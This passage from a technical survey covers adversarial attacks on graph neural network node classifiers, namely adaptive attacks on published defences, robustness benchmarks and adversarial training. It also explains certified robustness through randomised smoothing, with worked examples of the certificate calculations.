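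## Attacks built against the defences, and standard benchmarks

None of those theorems guarantees that a particular prediction will withstand a chosen set of link changes, so the evidence for these defences is experimental. Most of the experiments used transfer attacks, in which researchers computed the attack on an undefended GCN and then applied it to the defended model. This tests a defence only against an attacker who does not know about it. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, is a harder test, and researchers had tested few defences this way before 2022.

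### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues collected 49 defences from major conferences and journals and sorted them by approach. Before running any experiments, they settled on seven that cover the main approaches, usually the most cited defence in each. The seven are Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN, RGCN, GNNGuard, the Soft Median and GRAND, which trains the model to make consistent predictions while blanking out the features of random nodes.

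They attacked each defence on Cora ML and Citeseer, using five random splits of the data. They ran both global and local attacks, each as evasion and as poisoning. The global attacks had budgets of up to 15% of all links. The local attacks had 120 targets per split, each with 1 to 25 links, and budgets of up to twice the target's number of links. Many defences did poorly with their published settings, so the team retuned them to resist adaptive attacks without losing clean accuracy. They tuned the GCN in the same way, which makes it a stronger baseline than usual.

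To compare defences across budgets, they plotted accuracy under the strongest attack found at each budget and measured the area under the curve. For global attacks they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores the links:

$$\mathrm{RAUC} \propto \int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db.$$

Here $c(b)$ is the accuracy at budget $b$, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that doesn't use the links, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the two are equal. Beyond $b_0$, a defender would do better to ignore the graph and use the MLP. The score is 0 for a model no better than the MLP and 1 for a model with perfect accuracy.

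Suppose the network without links has 64% accuracy. A defence that starts at 84% and falls in a straight line to 64% at a budget of 8% covers an area of 20 × 8/2 = 80. One that starts at 80% and reaches 64% at the same budget covers an area of 16 × 8/2 = 64, so losing clean accuracy lowers the score. If a better attack brings the first defence down to 64% at a budget of 4%, its area halves to 40.

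The table gives these scores for global evasion attacks on Cora ML. The middle column uses the strongest attacks built against the GCN, and the last column uses attacks built against the model in that row.

| Model | Attack built against the GCN | Attack built against this model |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| RGCN | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Pro-GNN | 0.27 | 0.21 |
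| GNNGuard | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| GRAND | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Soft Median | 0.40 | 0.29 |

When the attack is built against the undefended GCN, all seven defences score higher than the GCN, and GNNGuard and the Soft Median score almost twice as high. When a separate attack is built against each model, only the Soft Median stays clearly ahead of the GCN. Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard score lower than the GCN, and SVD-GCN scores barely higher than a model that ignores the graph.

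Across all settings, adaptive attacks lowered the scores by about 40% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Under global attack, almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the rest made little difference. GRAND and the Soft Median kept some of their advantage in some settings, though less than originally reported.

SVD-GCN did by far the worst. A poisoning attack on 2.5% of Cora ML's links reduced its accuracy to 24%, and an evasion attack on 5% reduced it to 9%. For comparison, Hou and colleagues measured 75.3% for an undefended GCN after an adaptive evasion attack with the same 5% budget. SVD-GCN's designers had tested it against their own adaptive attack, LowBlow. That attack did less damage, even though it could make fractional changes throughout the adjacency matrix, which the usual threat model doesn't allow. A defence can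 therefore survive its designers' own adaptive attack and still have a serious weakness.

The ranking of the defences also depended on the graph. GRAND was a good choice on Citeseer but less so on Cora ML. Researchers develop most defences on these two graphs, so robustness on other graphs is uncertain. Mujkanovic and colleagues found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Models that were more accurate without an attack also tended to resist attacks better.

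### Why a known filter can be avoided

Many defences are based on a property that distinguishes the links added by one attack, often Nettack, from genuine links. The defence removes or down-weights links with that property. But the property is specific to that attack, and an attacker who knows the rule can choose links that lack it. A filter that blocked 99% of Cora's 3.7 million node pairs would still leave about 37,000 to choose from, and an attack on one node needs only a few.

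Jaccard-GCN's filter would still help if the links it lets through did much less damage, but evidently they do not. Successful adaptive attacks on Jaccard-GCN joined nodes of different classes about as often as attacks on a plain GCN did, so a shared word is too weak a sign that two papers share a topic.

The changes that worked best differed between defences. Global attacks on SVD-GCN tended to add links between well-connected nodes, which had about 20 links on average, compared with 2 for the nodes linked in attacks on the GCN. SVD-GCN's compression does not remove these added links because the large patterns it preserves are concentrated on well-connected nodes. Deleting links was more useful against GNNGuard and the Soft Median than against the GCN, because these two defences reweight the remaining links but cannot restore deleted ones. Deletions made up 14% of the changes in local attacks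 on GNNGuard and 17% on the Soft Median, compared with 2% on the GCN.

Attackers can also adapt to defences that add penalties to the training loss by including the same penalties when choosing changes. Some defences contain steps that make gradients unreliable or zero, so a standard attack that uses gradients to choose changes may fail even though damaging changes exist.

Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour to build a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. They argue that anyone proposing a defence should make a reasonable effort to break it first. To make this easier, they published their altered graphs as a preliminary test for new defences. A defence that does badly on any of these graphs is not robust, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness. For example, SVD-GCN would have partly passed on the graphs built against other models, with an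 evasion score between 0.25 and 0.30, but the attack built against SVD-GCN itself reduced the score to 0.02.

### Benchmarks with a less informed attacker

A benchmark fixes the graphs, attack budgets and training procedure so that results for different methods are comparable. Zheng, Zou and colleagues released the Graph Robustness Benchmark in 2021. It concentrates on global evasion and, as Mujkanovic and colleagues point out, uses only transfer attacks. Ngo and colleagues note that the benchmark omits poisoning and attacks on single nodes, and does not distinguish homophilous from heterophilous graphs.

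Their own benchmark, from May 2026, covers those cases in over 453,000 experiments. It uses six graphs and seven attacks, including the simple baseline that picks links from node degrees and features. It tests eight defences according to the abstract, but nine according to the methods section. The setting is grey-box, so each attack uses a surrogate model, which stays the same whichever model is being attacked.

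Ngo and colleagues tuned every model on validation data and used five data splits, with three runs on each. In each run they attacked 50 nodes that the model had classified correctly, changing between one and five links per node. The score is the percentage of those nodes that the model then misclassifies. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the seven attacks when each could change one link per node.

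| Graph | GCN, evasion | GNNGuard, evasion | GCN, poisoning | GNNGuard, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13.2–32.1 | 6.3–8.4 | 15.5–33.5 | 6.9–10.3 |
| Citeseer | 15.2–34.5 | 3.1–4.7 | 16.3–36.4 | 3.2–6.0 |
| PubMed | 10.9–35.9 | 2.5–6.5 | 9.7–35.6 | 4.3–6.5 |

GNNGuard was the best defence on these homophilous graphs, followed by GRAND. Averaged over the three graphs and seven attacks, GNNGuard misclassified 5.01% of the targets under evasion and 5.92% under poisoning.

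The simple baseline did surprisingly well against defended models. On PubMed it was the most effective of the seven attacks on GNNGuard, although it was the least effective on the GCN. Across budgets of one to five links, it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 defended evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Ngo and colleagues therefore doubt how much the sophisticated attacks have gained. The results also suggest that those attacks, which optimised their changes for an undefended surrogate, mostly chose links that the defences block.

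On the heterophilous graph Chameleon, GNNGuard deleted every link. Every attack then had a success rate of zero, because changing links cannot affect a model that uses none. Ngo and colleagues rightly describe this as fragility. The benchmark's score counts only the nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it does not penalise a defence for discarding useful information. A network that ignores the links gets a perfect score under evasion, but zero on Mujkanovic and colleagues' scale.

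The best defence on the two heterophilous graphs was RUNG, which cuts off neighbours whose representations are too far from the node's own. Evasion attacks that changed one link fooled RUNG on at most 2.7% of targets, while some fooled the GCN on more than 60%. Poisoning attacks fooled RUNG more often, on 6% to 21% of targets.

### Nodes with few links

Low-degree nodes were much easier to attack. Ngo and colleagues report that when they targeted the best-connected nodes, attacks on undefended models succeeded on only 5% to 28% of them. Most earlier evaluations included few well-connected targets and used small graphs with few links per node, so they may have overestimated how vulnerable GNNs are in practice.

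Most of this difference probably comes from the fixed budget, because one hostile link has less influence among many genuine ones. When Mujkanovic and colleagues set the budget in proportion to each target's number of links, well-connected nodes were about as easy to attack as the others, so the number of changes needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of links. A fixed budget is more realistic if each link takes the attacker about the same effort or money, such as a fake account or a payment. In that case, defenders should protect nodes with few links first, as Ngo and colleagues suggest.

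Two other findings make older results hard to compare. On Cora and Citeseer, tuned models were generally easier to attack than models with fixed settings, and for one combination of attack and model the poisoning success rate differed by about 15% on average between the two. On OGB-arXiv, only three of the seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit, and only against two undefended models. There is therefore the least evidence about the large networks that a real attacker might target.

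### Why the results for GNNGuard differ

Ngo and colleagues found GNNGuard to be the best defence on homophilous graphs, while Mujkanovic and colleagues found it worse than no defence. The results differ mainly because Ngo and colleagues left out attacks designed to get around each defence's mechanism. In Mujkanovic and colleagues' tests, GNNGuard scored 0.39 under the attack built against the GCN, above the GCN's 0.21, but only 0.15 under the attack built against GNNGuard.

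The budgets and measures also differ. A defence can have a low misclassification rate after one changed link and still have poor accuracy after many. The model differs too, because Mujkanovic and colleagues followed GNNGuard's published code, which switches off the learned pruning step described in Zhang and Zitnik's paper and instead deletes links below a fixed similarity threshold.

Ngo and colleagues ran one attack, PR-BCD, directly against the defended models, and it performed only marginally better or worse than the version that used a surrogate model. This is weak evidence for the defences. Running a standard attack on a defended model is easier than designing an attack around the defence, but obstacles such as a similarity cut-off can mislead a gradient method. Mujkanovic and colleagues dealt with such obstacles separately for each defence.

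Ngo and colleagues chose their threat model because, in practice, neither side usually has access to the other's model or strategy. They call white-box access a strong and often unrealistic assumption. They argue that testing only against an all-knowing attacker could lead a company to reject a defence that would stop most of the attacks it will face. Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything and that transfer attacks matter for security. They argue for adaptive attacks on the grounds that surviving a transfer attack shows only that a defence blocks a narrow set of changes, and that a model that survives the strongest known attack is less likely to have an undiscovered weakness.

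Attacks built against Jaccard-GCN, which, like GNNGuard, filters by similarity, lowered GNNGuard's evasion score only to 0.36, which suggests that knowing the general type of defence helps an attacker little. Poisoning attacks, however, can do considerable damage even when built against a different defence. Those built against Pro-GNN lowered GNNGuard's score to 0.15, compared with 0.26 for those built against the GCN.

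An attacker who knows a defence's design but not its trained parameters may be almost as effective as one with full access. Hou and colleagues built an attack on one trained copy of RUNG and applied it to another, where it was only slightly weaker than a direct attack. The code for GNNGuard and RUNG is public, so a capable attacker who guesses which defence is in use could train a copy. The benchmark is a reasonable guide for defenders who can keep their choice of defence secret or who expect unsophisticated attackers, but the adaptive results are a better guide for others.

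### Adversarial training

Mujkanovic and colleagues did not test adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked graphs. In each round the trainer attacks the current model and then updates the model to classify the attacked graph correctly. Formally, this approximates

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\hat G\in\mathcal B(G)}\ \sum_{i}\ell\big(f_\theta(\hat G)_i,\,y_i\big),$$

where $\mathcal B(G)$ is the set of graphs that the attacker can reach within the budget, $y_i$ is node $i$'s label and $\ell$ is the training loss. Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have held up for images. Xu and colleagues had reported gains for GNNs in 2019, but Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, traced most of them to something else.

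The standard set-up for evasion tests is flawed because the model sees the clean graph, including the test nodes, during training. A defence could store that graph and use it in place of any graph that arrives later. It would appear perfectly robust, since no attack could change its predictions or lower its accuracy, but it would be useless on a graph that also changes for legitimate reasons.

Earlier work had come close to this by accident when it combined adversarial training with self-training, in which one model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes and a second model trains on those predictions. The first model makes its predictions from the clean graph, so they give the second model information about the clean test nodes. Gosch and colleagues found that self-training accounted for most of the robustness, and that adversarial training without it could make a GCN less robust. When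 they used GPRGNN, a more flexible model, accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant under severe attacks. The model had learned to match each node's features to its predicted label and to ignore the links.

They therefore removed the test nodes from the training graph and started again. GPRGNN first computes class scores $H$ from the features alone and then combines them over increasing distances:

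$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat A^k H\right).$$

Here $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, and the model learns the weights $\gamma_k$, which control how much information from $k$ steps away contributes. If only $\gamma_0$ is non-zero, the model ignores the links. A GCN can't learn such weights because its architecture fixes the pattern of averaging.

Gosch and colleagues also questioned the usual global budget, which caps the total number of changes but lets the attacker replace a node's entire neighbourhood. The node's original label may then no longer be correct. When they trained GPRGNN against such an attacker on a small social network, it learned to ignore the links almost completely. They designed LR-BCD, a version of PR-BCD that also limits the changes at each node, in most experiments to half the node's number of links. A model trained against LR-BCD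 still used the links.

The table shows percentage accuracy on Citeseer after adaptive evasion attacks with a 25% budget, averaged over three splits.

| Model | Clean | Attack with limit per node | Attack without limit per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| GCN, trained against LR-BCD | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| Soft Median | 72.9 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| GPRGNN | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GPRGNN, trained against LR-BCD | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
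| GPRGNN, trained against PR-BCD | 72.6 | 68.5 | 64.3 |

GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD lost under four points to the attack with a limit per node, while the GCN lost almost 27. The small loss depended on both the flexible model and the adversarial training, since GPRGNN with ordinary training lost over 23 points and the adversarially trained GCN lost almost 16. Each version did best against the type of attack it had trained on, so a defender has to decide in advance which changes are plausible.

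The gains extended to heterophilous graphs. On Squirrel, training against LR-BCD raised GPRGNN's accuracy under a 25% attack from 28.4% to 33.8%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 40.0% to 37.8%. The method is poorly suited to defending against poisoning because it needs a clean graph to train on. If the attacker has already altered the graph, training the model to keep its predictions stable around that graph could reinforce the attack.

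### RUNG's adaptive tests

Hou and colleagues designed RUNG after Mujkanovic and colleagues published their results, and tested it against adaptive attacks from the start. They also tested some of the same defences as the earlier study, which provides a check on its findings. On Cora ML, when the attacker could change as many links as each target node had, Pro-GNN classified 4.0% of the targets correctly, Jaccard-GCN 4.7% and GRAND 7.3%, all close to the undefended GCN's 2.7%. The Soft Median did best among the defences that both teams tested, at 46.7%, but was well below RUNG's 70.7%.

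RUNG's result is strong evidence by the standards of this field, but RUNG's designers ran the attacks themselves. They used PGD, a gradient method, and a cut-off like RUNG's can prevent such methods from finding edge changes that would help the attacker. A gradient-free attack designed by someone else would be a valuable further test.

### Attacks without gradients

*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) showed that even undefended models are more vulnerable than gradient attacks had suggested. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a link's weight, but a real link is either present or absent, and adding one can have the opposite effect to the one the gradient predicts. Gradients also treat changes one at a time, although two changes that each help the attacker can cancel out when made together.

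EvA, an evolutionary attack, searches directly over sets of link changes. It starts with many random sets, measures the model's accuracy under each, and repeatedly recombines and alters the most damaging ones. It needs the model's predictions but not its parameters, and it works on any defence without redesign. In the reported experiments, it lowered accuracy by about 11% more on average than the best earlier attack.

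The table compares EvA with PR-BCD on Cora ML, with a budget of 10% of the attacked nodes' links. The test nodes were absent from training, as Gosch and colleagues recommend.

| Model | Accuracy under PR-BCD | Accuracy under EvA |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| GCN, trained against PR-BCD | 64.1% | 49.1% |
| GPRGNN | 57.9% | 42.2% |
| GPRGNN, trained against LR-BCD | 66.9% | 56.6% |

Adversarial training still helps against an attack not used in training. It made GPRGNN 14 points more accurate under EvA. But testing with PR-BCD overstated the trained model's accuracy under attack by about ten points. Training against EvA added only a little more robustness. The Soft Median again held up fairly well. EvA needed a budget of at least 20% to push the Soft Median's accuracy below that of a network that ignores the links, whereas about 5% was enough for many of the other models, including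 some with defences. Akhondzadeh and colleagues did not test GNNGuard or RUNG.

EvA's advantage over PR-BCD depends on the budget. On single nodes, PR-BCD was better with one change and EvA with two or more, which would be expected if gradients miss interactions between changes. With up to ten changes per node on Cora ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on 2. However, EvA's standard settings use 1,024 candidate sets and 500 rounds, or about half a million evaluations of the model. An attacker with a copy of the model could run that many, but one who has to query a company's live system probably could not. The attack also needs the true labels of the target nodes to measure accuracy.

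Because EvA can optimise any measurable objective, Akhondzadeh and colleagues also used it to attack two kinds of guarantee. One comes from conformal prediction, which gives each node a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. This guarantee assumes that the test nodes are statistically interchangeable with the labelled nodes used for calibration. EvA's link changes broke that assumption, and the share of sets containing the true label fell quickly as the budget grew.

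EvA also attacked the robustness certificate from randomised smoothing, which classifies a node by majority vote over many randomly altered copies of the graph. If the majority is large enough, the classification provably survives a stated number of link changes. EvA searched for changes that would shrink these majorities so that fewer nodes qualified for a certificate. It was tested on an adversarially trained GPRGNN on Cora ML, with certificates covering up to three deleted links. After EvA changed 5% of the links, certified accuracy fell below the accuracy of a network that ignores links and so is unaffected by changes to them.

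The certificates remain valid under this attack. A certificate for the clean graph covers up to three deletions, and EvA's budget was far larger. A certificate issued for the attacked graph covers only further changes to a graph that already contains the attacker's links. But fewer predictions can be certified after the attack, so a bank that sends every uncertified prediction to a human reviewer would have many more cases to review. The bank might not realise why, because the smoothed model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same and a check on labelled nodes would have shown nothing unusual.

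## Certificates from randomised smoothing

Adaptive attacks broke several defences that had looked strong in their designers' tests, and a better attack may still break the others. Randomised smoothing can instead prove that no set of link changes within a stated budget will change a node's predicted class. The proof uses only a model's predictions on randomly altered copies of the graph, so it works with any GNN. But it covers the majority vote over those predictions, not the GNN on its own.

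### How a vote becomes a proof

The GNN that supplies the answers is the base classifier $f$. A random procedure $\phi$ adds and deletes links in the graph $G$, and the smoothed classifier $g$ gives node $v$ the class that $f$ predicts most often on the resulting noisy copies:

$$g_v(G) = \arg\max_y \Pr\big(f_v(\phi(G)) = y\big).$$

Suppose an attacker turns $G$ into $G'$ by adding one link. The noise sometimes deletes that link, producing a copy that could also have come from $G$. The base classifier gives the same answer on that copy either way. The votes on copies of $G$ therefore limit how much the votes on copies of $G'$ can differ from them.

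To compute this limit, let $y^*$ be the winning class on the clean graph and $p$ its share of the vote. The proof assumes nothing else about $f$. It considers every possible classifier $h$ with the same share $p$ on the clean graph and finds the lowest share that any of them could have on the attacked one:

$$\rho = \min_h\ \Pr\big(h(\phi(G'))=y^*\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big(h(\phi(G))=y^*\big)=p.$$

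The real base classifier is one of these, so its share for $y^*$ on the attacked graph is at least $\rho$. If $\rho$ is above one half, $y^*$ still has a majority, so the prediction stays the same.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, identifies the worst classifier. Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, explain that it predicts $y^*$ on the noisy graphs that are likely to come from the clean graph but unlikely to come from the attacked one. To find it, one sorts the possible noisy graphs $Z$ by the likelihood ratio $\Pr(\phi(G)=Z)/\Pr(\phi(G')=Z)$ and assigns $y^*$ to them in descending order until their total probability under the clean graph reaches $p$. Their total probability under the attacked graph is $\rho$.

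There are too many possible noisy graphs to list, so Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, group them by the ratio of their probabilities under the clean and attacked graphs. The noise treats each pair of nodes independently, so the pairs that the attacker left alone cancel out, and the ratio depends only on how many of the changed pairs the noise flips. An attack that adds $r_a$ links and deletes $r_d$ therefore gives only $r_a+r_d+1$ groups, whatever the size of the graph. In an earlier method, the number of groups could grow with the fourth power of the number of nodes.

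The answer also depends only on the numbers of added links ($r_a$) and deleted links ($r_d$), not on which node pairs the attacker changes. Six short calculations, one for each split between additions and deletions, therefore cover all of the roughly 5 × 10³⁰ ways to change five node pairs in Cora.

### Different noise for links and non-links

Smoothing schemes before 2020 flipped every entry with the same probability, which does not work for sparse graphs. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes with about six links each. As Bojchevski and colleagues point out, flipping each pair with probability 0.01 would add around 28 random links per node. It would also delete only 1% of the real links, which is too little noise for a useful certificate.

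They therefore use two probabilities. The noise deletes each existing link with probability $p_-$, which can be large, and adds each missing link with probability $p_+$, which has to be small. If the noise flips $q$ of the pairs that the attacker changed, counting from their state in the clean graph, the likelihood ratio is

$$\eta_q = \left(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r_a}\left(\frac{1-p_-}{p_+}\right)^{r_d}\left(\frac{p_+\,p_-}{(1-p_+)(1-p_-)}\right)^{q}.$$

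They measured the benefit on node features, which are also mostly zeros. With a single flip probability of 0.1, the average node kept its class under about two added or two deleted feature entries. With separate probabilities of $p_+=0.01$ and $p_-=0.6$, the averages rose to 3.4 additions and 10.0 deletions. They report an even larger advantage for links.

### A worked example

This example uses the same two probabilities and assumes the winning class has a vote share of 0.9. If the attacker adds one link, the noisy copies fall into two groups.

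| Noisy copy | Probability from the clean graph | Probability from the attacked graph | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the attacker's link | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.65 |
| With the attacker's link | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.025 |

The worst classifier has its entire 0.9 share in the first group, because that group has the higher ratio. It predicts $y^*$ on 0.9/0.99, or 91%, of the copies without the link and on none of the copies with it. Its share on the attacked graph is then 0.91 × 0.60 ≈ 0.545, which is above one half, so the node has a certificate for one added link.

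If an attacker adds two links, a copy made from the clean graph contains neither with probability 0.9801, compared with 0.36 for a copy made from the attacked graph. The bound falls to 0.9/0.9801 × 0.36 ≈ 0.331, so there is no certificate.

If the attacker instead deletes two links, copies that contain at least one of them make up 0.64 of the clean graph's copies but only 0.02 of the attacked graph's. These copies account for 0.64 of the worst classifier's share. The remaining 0.26 must come from copies with neither link, which make up 0.36 of the clean graph's copies and 0.98 of the attacked graph's. The bound is 0.02 + 0.26/0.36 × 0.98 ≈ 0.73, so the certificate holds.

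| Attack | Lowest possible share after the attack | Certificate? | Vote share needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link added | 0.545 | Yes | 0.825 |
| 2 links added | 0.331 | No | 0.986 |
| 1 link deleted | 0.835 | Yes | 0.697 |
| 2 links deleted | 0.728 | Yes | 0.816 |
| 3 links deleted | 0.551 | Yes | 0.889 |
| 4 links deleted | 0.259 | No | 0.933 |

Additions are harder to certify against because the noise rarely adds the link that the attacker chose. That link survives in 40% of the attacked graph's copies but appears in only 1% of the clean graph's. The clean vote therefore contains almost no information about copies with the link, so the proof has to assume that they all go to another class. After a deletion, by contrast, 99% of the attacked graph's copies lack the link, and so do 60% of the clean graph's.

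An addition probability of 0.01 is still too high for the links of a graph like Cora-ML. Bojchevski and colleagues used 0.00002 in a test that covered links and features together. With that value, the bounds in the example hardly change: they become 0.540 for one addition, 0.324 for two additions and 0.722 for two deletions.

A higher deletion probability would help against additions because the noise would remove the attacker's links more often. At $p_-=0.8$, the same vote share of 0.9 would certify two additions. However, the GNN would have to classify nodes from a fifth of their links, so its vote share would probably fall.

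Bojchevski and colleagues found that changes to links were generally harder to certify than changes to features, and that link additions were the hardest. Most nodes have few links, so adding a few to nodes of another class can actually change the prediction. They concluded that none of the three GNNs they tested was very robust, especially to link changes.

Setting $p_+$ to zero, so that the noise only deletes links, gave much better results for deletions. A certificate for deletions is also useful when an attacker has already added links to the graph. Deleting those links would restore the clean graph, so a certificate for that many deletions proves that the additions did not change the prediction. However, this setting puts a fixed limit on the number of additions that can be certified. With $p_+=0$ and $p_-=0.8$, the bound after $r_a$ additions is $0.8^{r_a}\,p$, so even a unanimous vote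 can certify no more than three.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute the exact vote share over all noisy graphs, so the method counts votes in a random sample. From that count it computes a Clopper–Pearson bound, the lowest true share consistent with the count at the chosen confidence level. A higher vote share always gives a higher $\rho$, so a lower bound on the share also gives a lower bound on $\rho$. Bojchevski and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy graphs to identify the winning class and a million to compute the bound, with 99% confidence.

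A larger sample can increase the number of deletions the method certifies, even if the vote share stays the same. If 9,000 of 10,000 votes are for the same class, the 99% lower bound is about 0.893, enough to certify three deletions in the example above. If 900 of 1,000 votes are for the same class, the bound is about 0.875, enough to certify only two.

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited number of edge changes. If all 10,000 votes agree, the lower bound on the winning class's probability is 0.9993 at 99.9% confidence. When the noise only deletes links, each with probability 0.8, this bound certifies the prediction against at most 29 deletions by an attacker.

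The confidence level applies to each node separately. If a company certifies 1,000 nodes at 99% confidence, the sample may have overstated the vote share for about ten of them. These certificates are therefore slightly weaker than ordinary proofs, although taking more samples can make the risk of error as small as desired.

Requiring a majority is also stricter than necessary when there are more than two classes, since the winning class only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. Bojchevski and colleagues derived a second version of the certificate that compares a lower bound for the winner with an upper bound for the runner-up. It certified slightly more nodes in most of their tests.

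### Attackers who control whole nodes

The sparsity-aware scheme counts individual changes, so it gives little protection against an attacker who takes over an account and rewrites its entire profile. A single Cora-ML node, for example, has 2,879 features. *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) provides a certificate for this attacker, who can change all the features of a few nodes at prediction time but cannot change any links.

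Their noise deletes each link with probability $p_d$ and, independently, masks all of a node's features with probability $p_a$. Either change can stop a hostile node's message from reaching the target. The proof assumes that the attacker wins whenever a single message gets through. If $\Delta$ is the probability of that event, no class's vote share can change by more than $\Delta$, so the prediction is safe when

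$$p_{\text{winner}} - \Delta > p_{\text{runner-up}} + \Delta.$$

In one setting for Cora-ML, $p_d$ was 0.31 and $p_a$ was 0.794. A hostile neighbour whose only path to the target is one link gets a message through with probability 0.69 × 0.206 ≈ 0.14, so the winning class needs a lead of 0.28. For a hostile node whose only path is two links long, the probability is 0.69² × 0.206 ≈ 0.10 and the required lead is 0.20. The certificate is therefore stronger against distant attackers. The sparsity-aware scheme cannot account for distance because it does not model how messages travel.

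Removing links before smoothing also leaves fewer paths for hostile messages. Scholten and colleagues cut Cora-ML's links from 15,962 to 14,606 (counting each direction separately) and could then certify considerably more nodes against attackers two links away, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. They assumed that the attacker acts after the links are removed and cannot influence the removal.

The scheme needs few samples. On Cora-ML its certificates stopped improving after 2,000 noisy copies, which took 17 seconds, while the 2020 scheme took up to 25 minutes for a million copies. The certificates stop improving early partly because the scheme cannot certify even a unanimous vote once $\Delta$ reaches one half. With masking alone and $p_a=0.85$, it can certify against at most four hostile nodes.

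Message-interception certificates do not cover an attacker who adds unknown links, because each new link may open new paths to the target. They can cover fake accounts, but only if the defender knows how those accounts connect to the target.

Hierarchical smoothing covers an attacker who makes a limited number of feature changes at a few nodes. The noise selects each node with probability $s$ and alters only the selected nodes' features. If the attacker controls $m$ nodes, the noise misses at least one of them with probability $\Delta = 1-s^m$, and the proof counts the votes from noisy copies where this happens as lost. It adjusts the vote share $p$ to $(p-\Delta)/(1-\Delta)$, passes this to an ordinary smoothing certificate, and multiplies the result by $1-\Delta$.

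For example, with one hostile node, $s=0.81$ and a vote share of 0.95, the adjusted share is (0.95 − 0.19)/0.81 ≈ 0.94. If the attacker deletes two of the node's features and the noise has the same probabilities as in the worked example, the ordinary certificate gives 0.83. Multiplying this by 0.81 gives 0.67, so the prediction is safe.

Scholten and colleagues tested this on Cora-ML against an attacker who can delete up to 40 features of one node. The method gave better combinations of accuracy and certified accuracy than either adding noise at every node or masking whole nodes. They write that it could in principle include certificates for link changes, but they implemented it only for feature changes.

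### AuditVotes

More noise allows certificates for larger budgets but makes the base classifier less accurate. In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this loss of accuracy by repairing each noisy graph before the GNN classifies it and discarding unreliable votes afterwards. They add both steps to Bojchevski and colleagues' scheme.

The repair step, graph augmentation, scores every pair of nodes by their features. The simplest version, JacAug, uses the Jaccard index. FAEAug trains a small neural network to predict links from features, and SimAug averages several cosine similarities with learned feature weights. The method then deletes low-scoring links from the noisy graph and adds links between high-scoring pairs:

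$$A' = A\circ(I>\tau) + (A=0)\circ(I>\xi).$$

Here $I$ is the matrix of scores, $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the comparisons equal 1 where true and 0 elsewhere. The thresholds $\tau$ and $\xi$ depend on the noise. For example, if $\phi$ deletes 80% of the links, the method sets $\xi$ so that about that many pairs score above it. The features stay fixed, so the method computes the scores only once for all the noisy copies.

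This step needs no new proof, because rewiring followed by a GNN is just another base classifier. Unlike with the Jaccard filter alone, knowing the rule doesn't help an attacker, because the certificate already covers every set of link changes within the budget. The certificate holds only if the attacker cannot change the features used to compute the scores.

The table shows certified accuracy against deleted links, with $p_+=0$, $p_-=0.8$ and a GCN as the base classifier. Lai and colleagues kept the test nodes out of the training graph. All figures are percentages.

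| Graph | Scheme | No deletions | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | Original smoothing | 70.0 | 59.6 | 55.0 | 51.7 |
| Citeseer | With SimAug | 73.8 | 67.1 | 63.2 | 60.8 |
| Cora-ML | Original smoothing | 78.1 | 65.1 | 54.9 | 48.8 |
| Cora-ML | With SimAug | 79.3 | 70.4 | 66.0 | 61.4 |
| PubMed | Original smoothing | 78.8 | 71.2 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| PubMed | With SimAug | 80.0 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 66.2 |

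SimAug adds 7 to 13 points at 20 deletions and slightly improves accuracy on the clean graph. A budget of 20 is large for graphs whose nodes mostly have a handful of links, and certifying a prediction at that budget requires a vote share above 99.4%. But in Hou and colleagues' tests on Cora-ML, a network that ignores the links reached 72.6% at every budget. The data splits differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the smoothed GCN loses its advantage on Cora-ML by about five deletions.

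Lai and colleagues also compared their method with GNNCert, which takes a vote over fixed pieces of the graph. On Cora-ML, GNNCert had a certified accuracy of 65.1% at seven changes and 5.7% at ten. Smoothing with SimAug had 68.5% and 66.0% at the same numbers of deletions. However, GNNCert's guarantee covers additions equally well, and its predictions took a fraction of a second.

The second step, conditional smoothing, counts a vote only if the GNN's confidence in it exceeds a threshold. Adding this filter to SimAug raised certified accuracy at 20 deletions to between 65.9% and 66.9% on the three graphs. Lai and colleagues state a theorem that the usual certificate remains valid for any filter that depends only on the noisy graph. However, their proof has a gap, because it uses the probability of each group of noisy graphs among all votes instead of only among the votes that the filter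 keeps.

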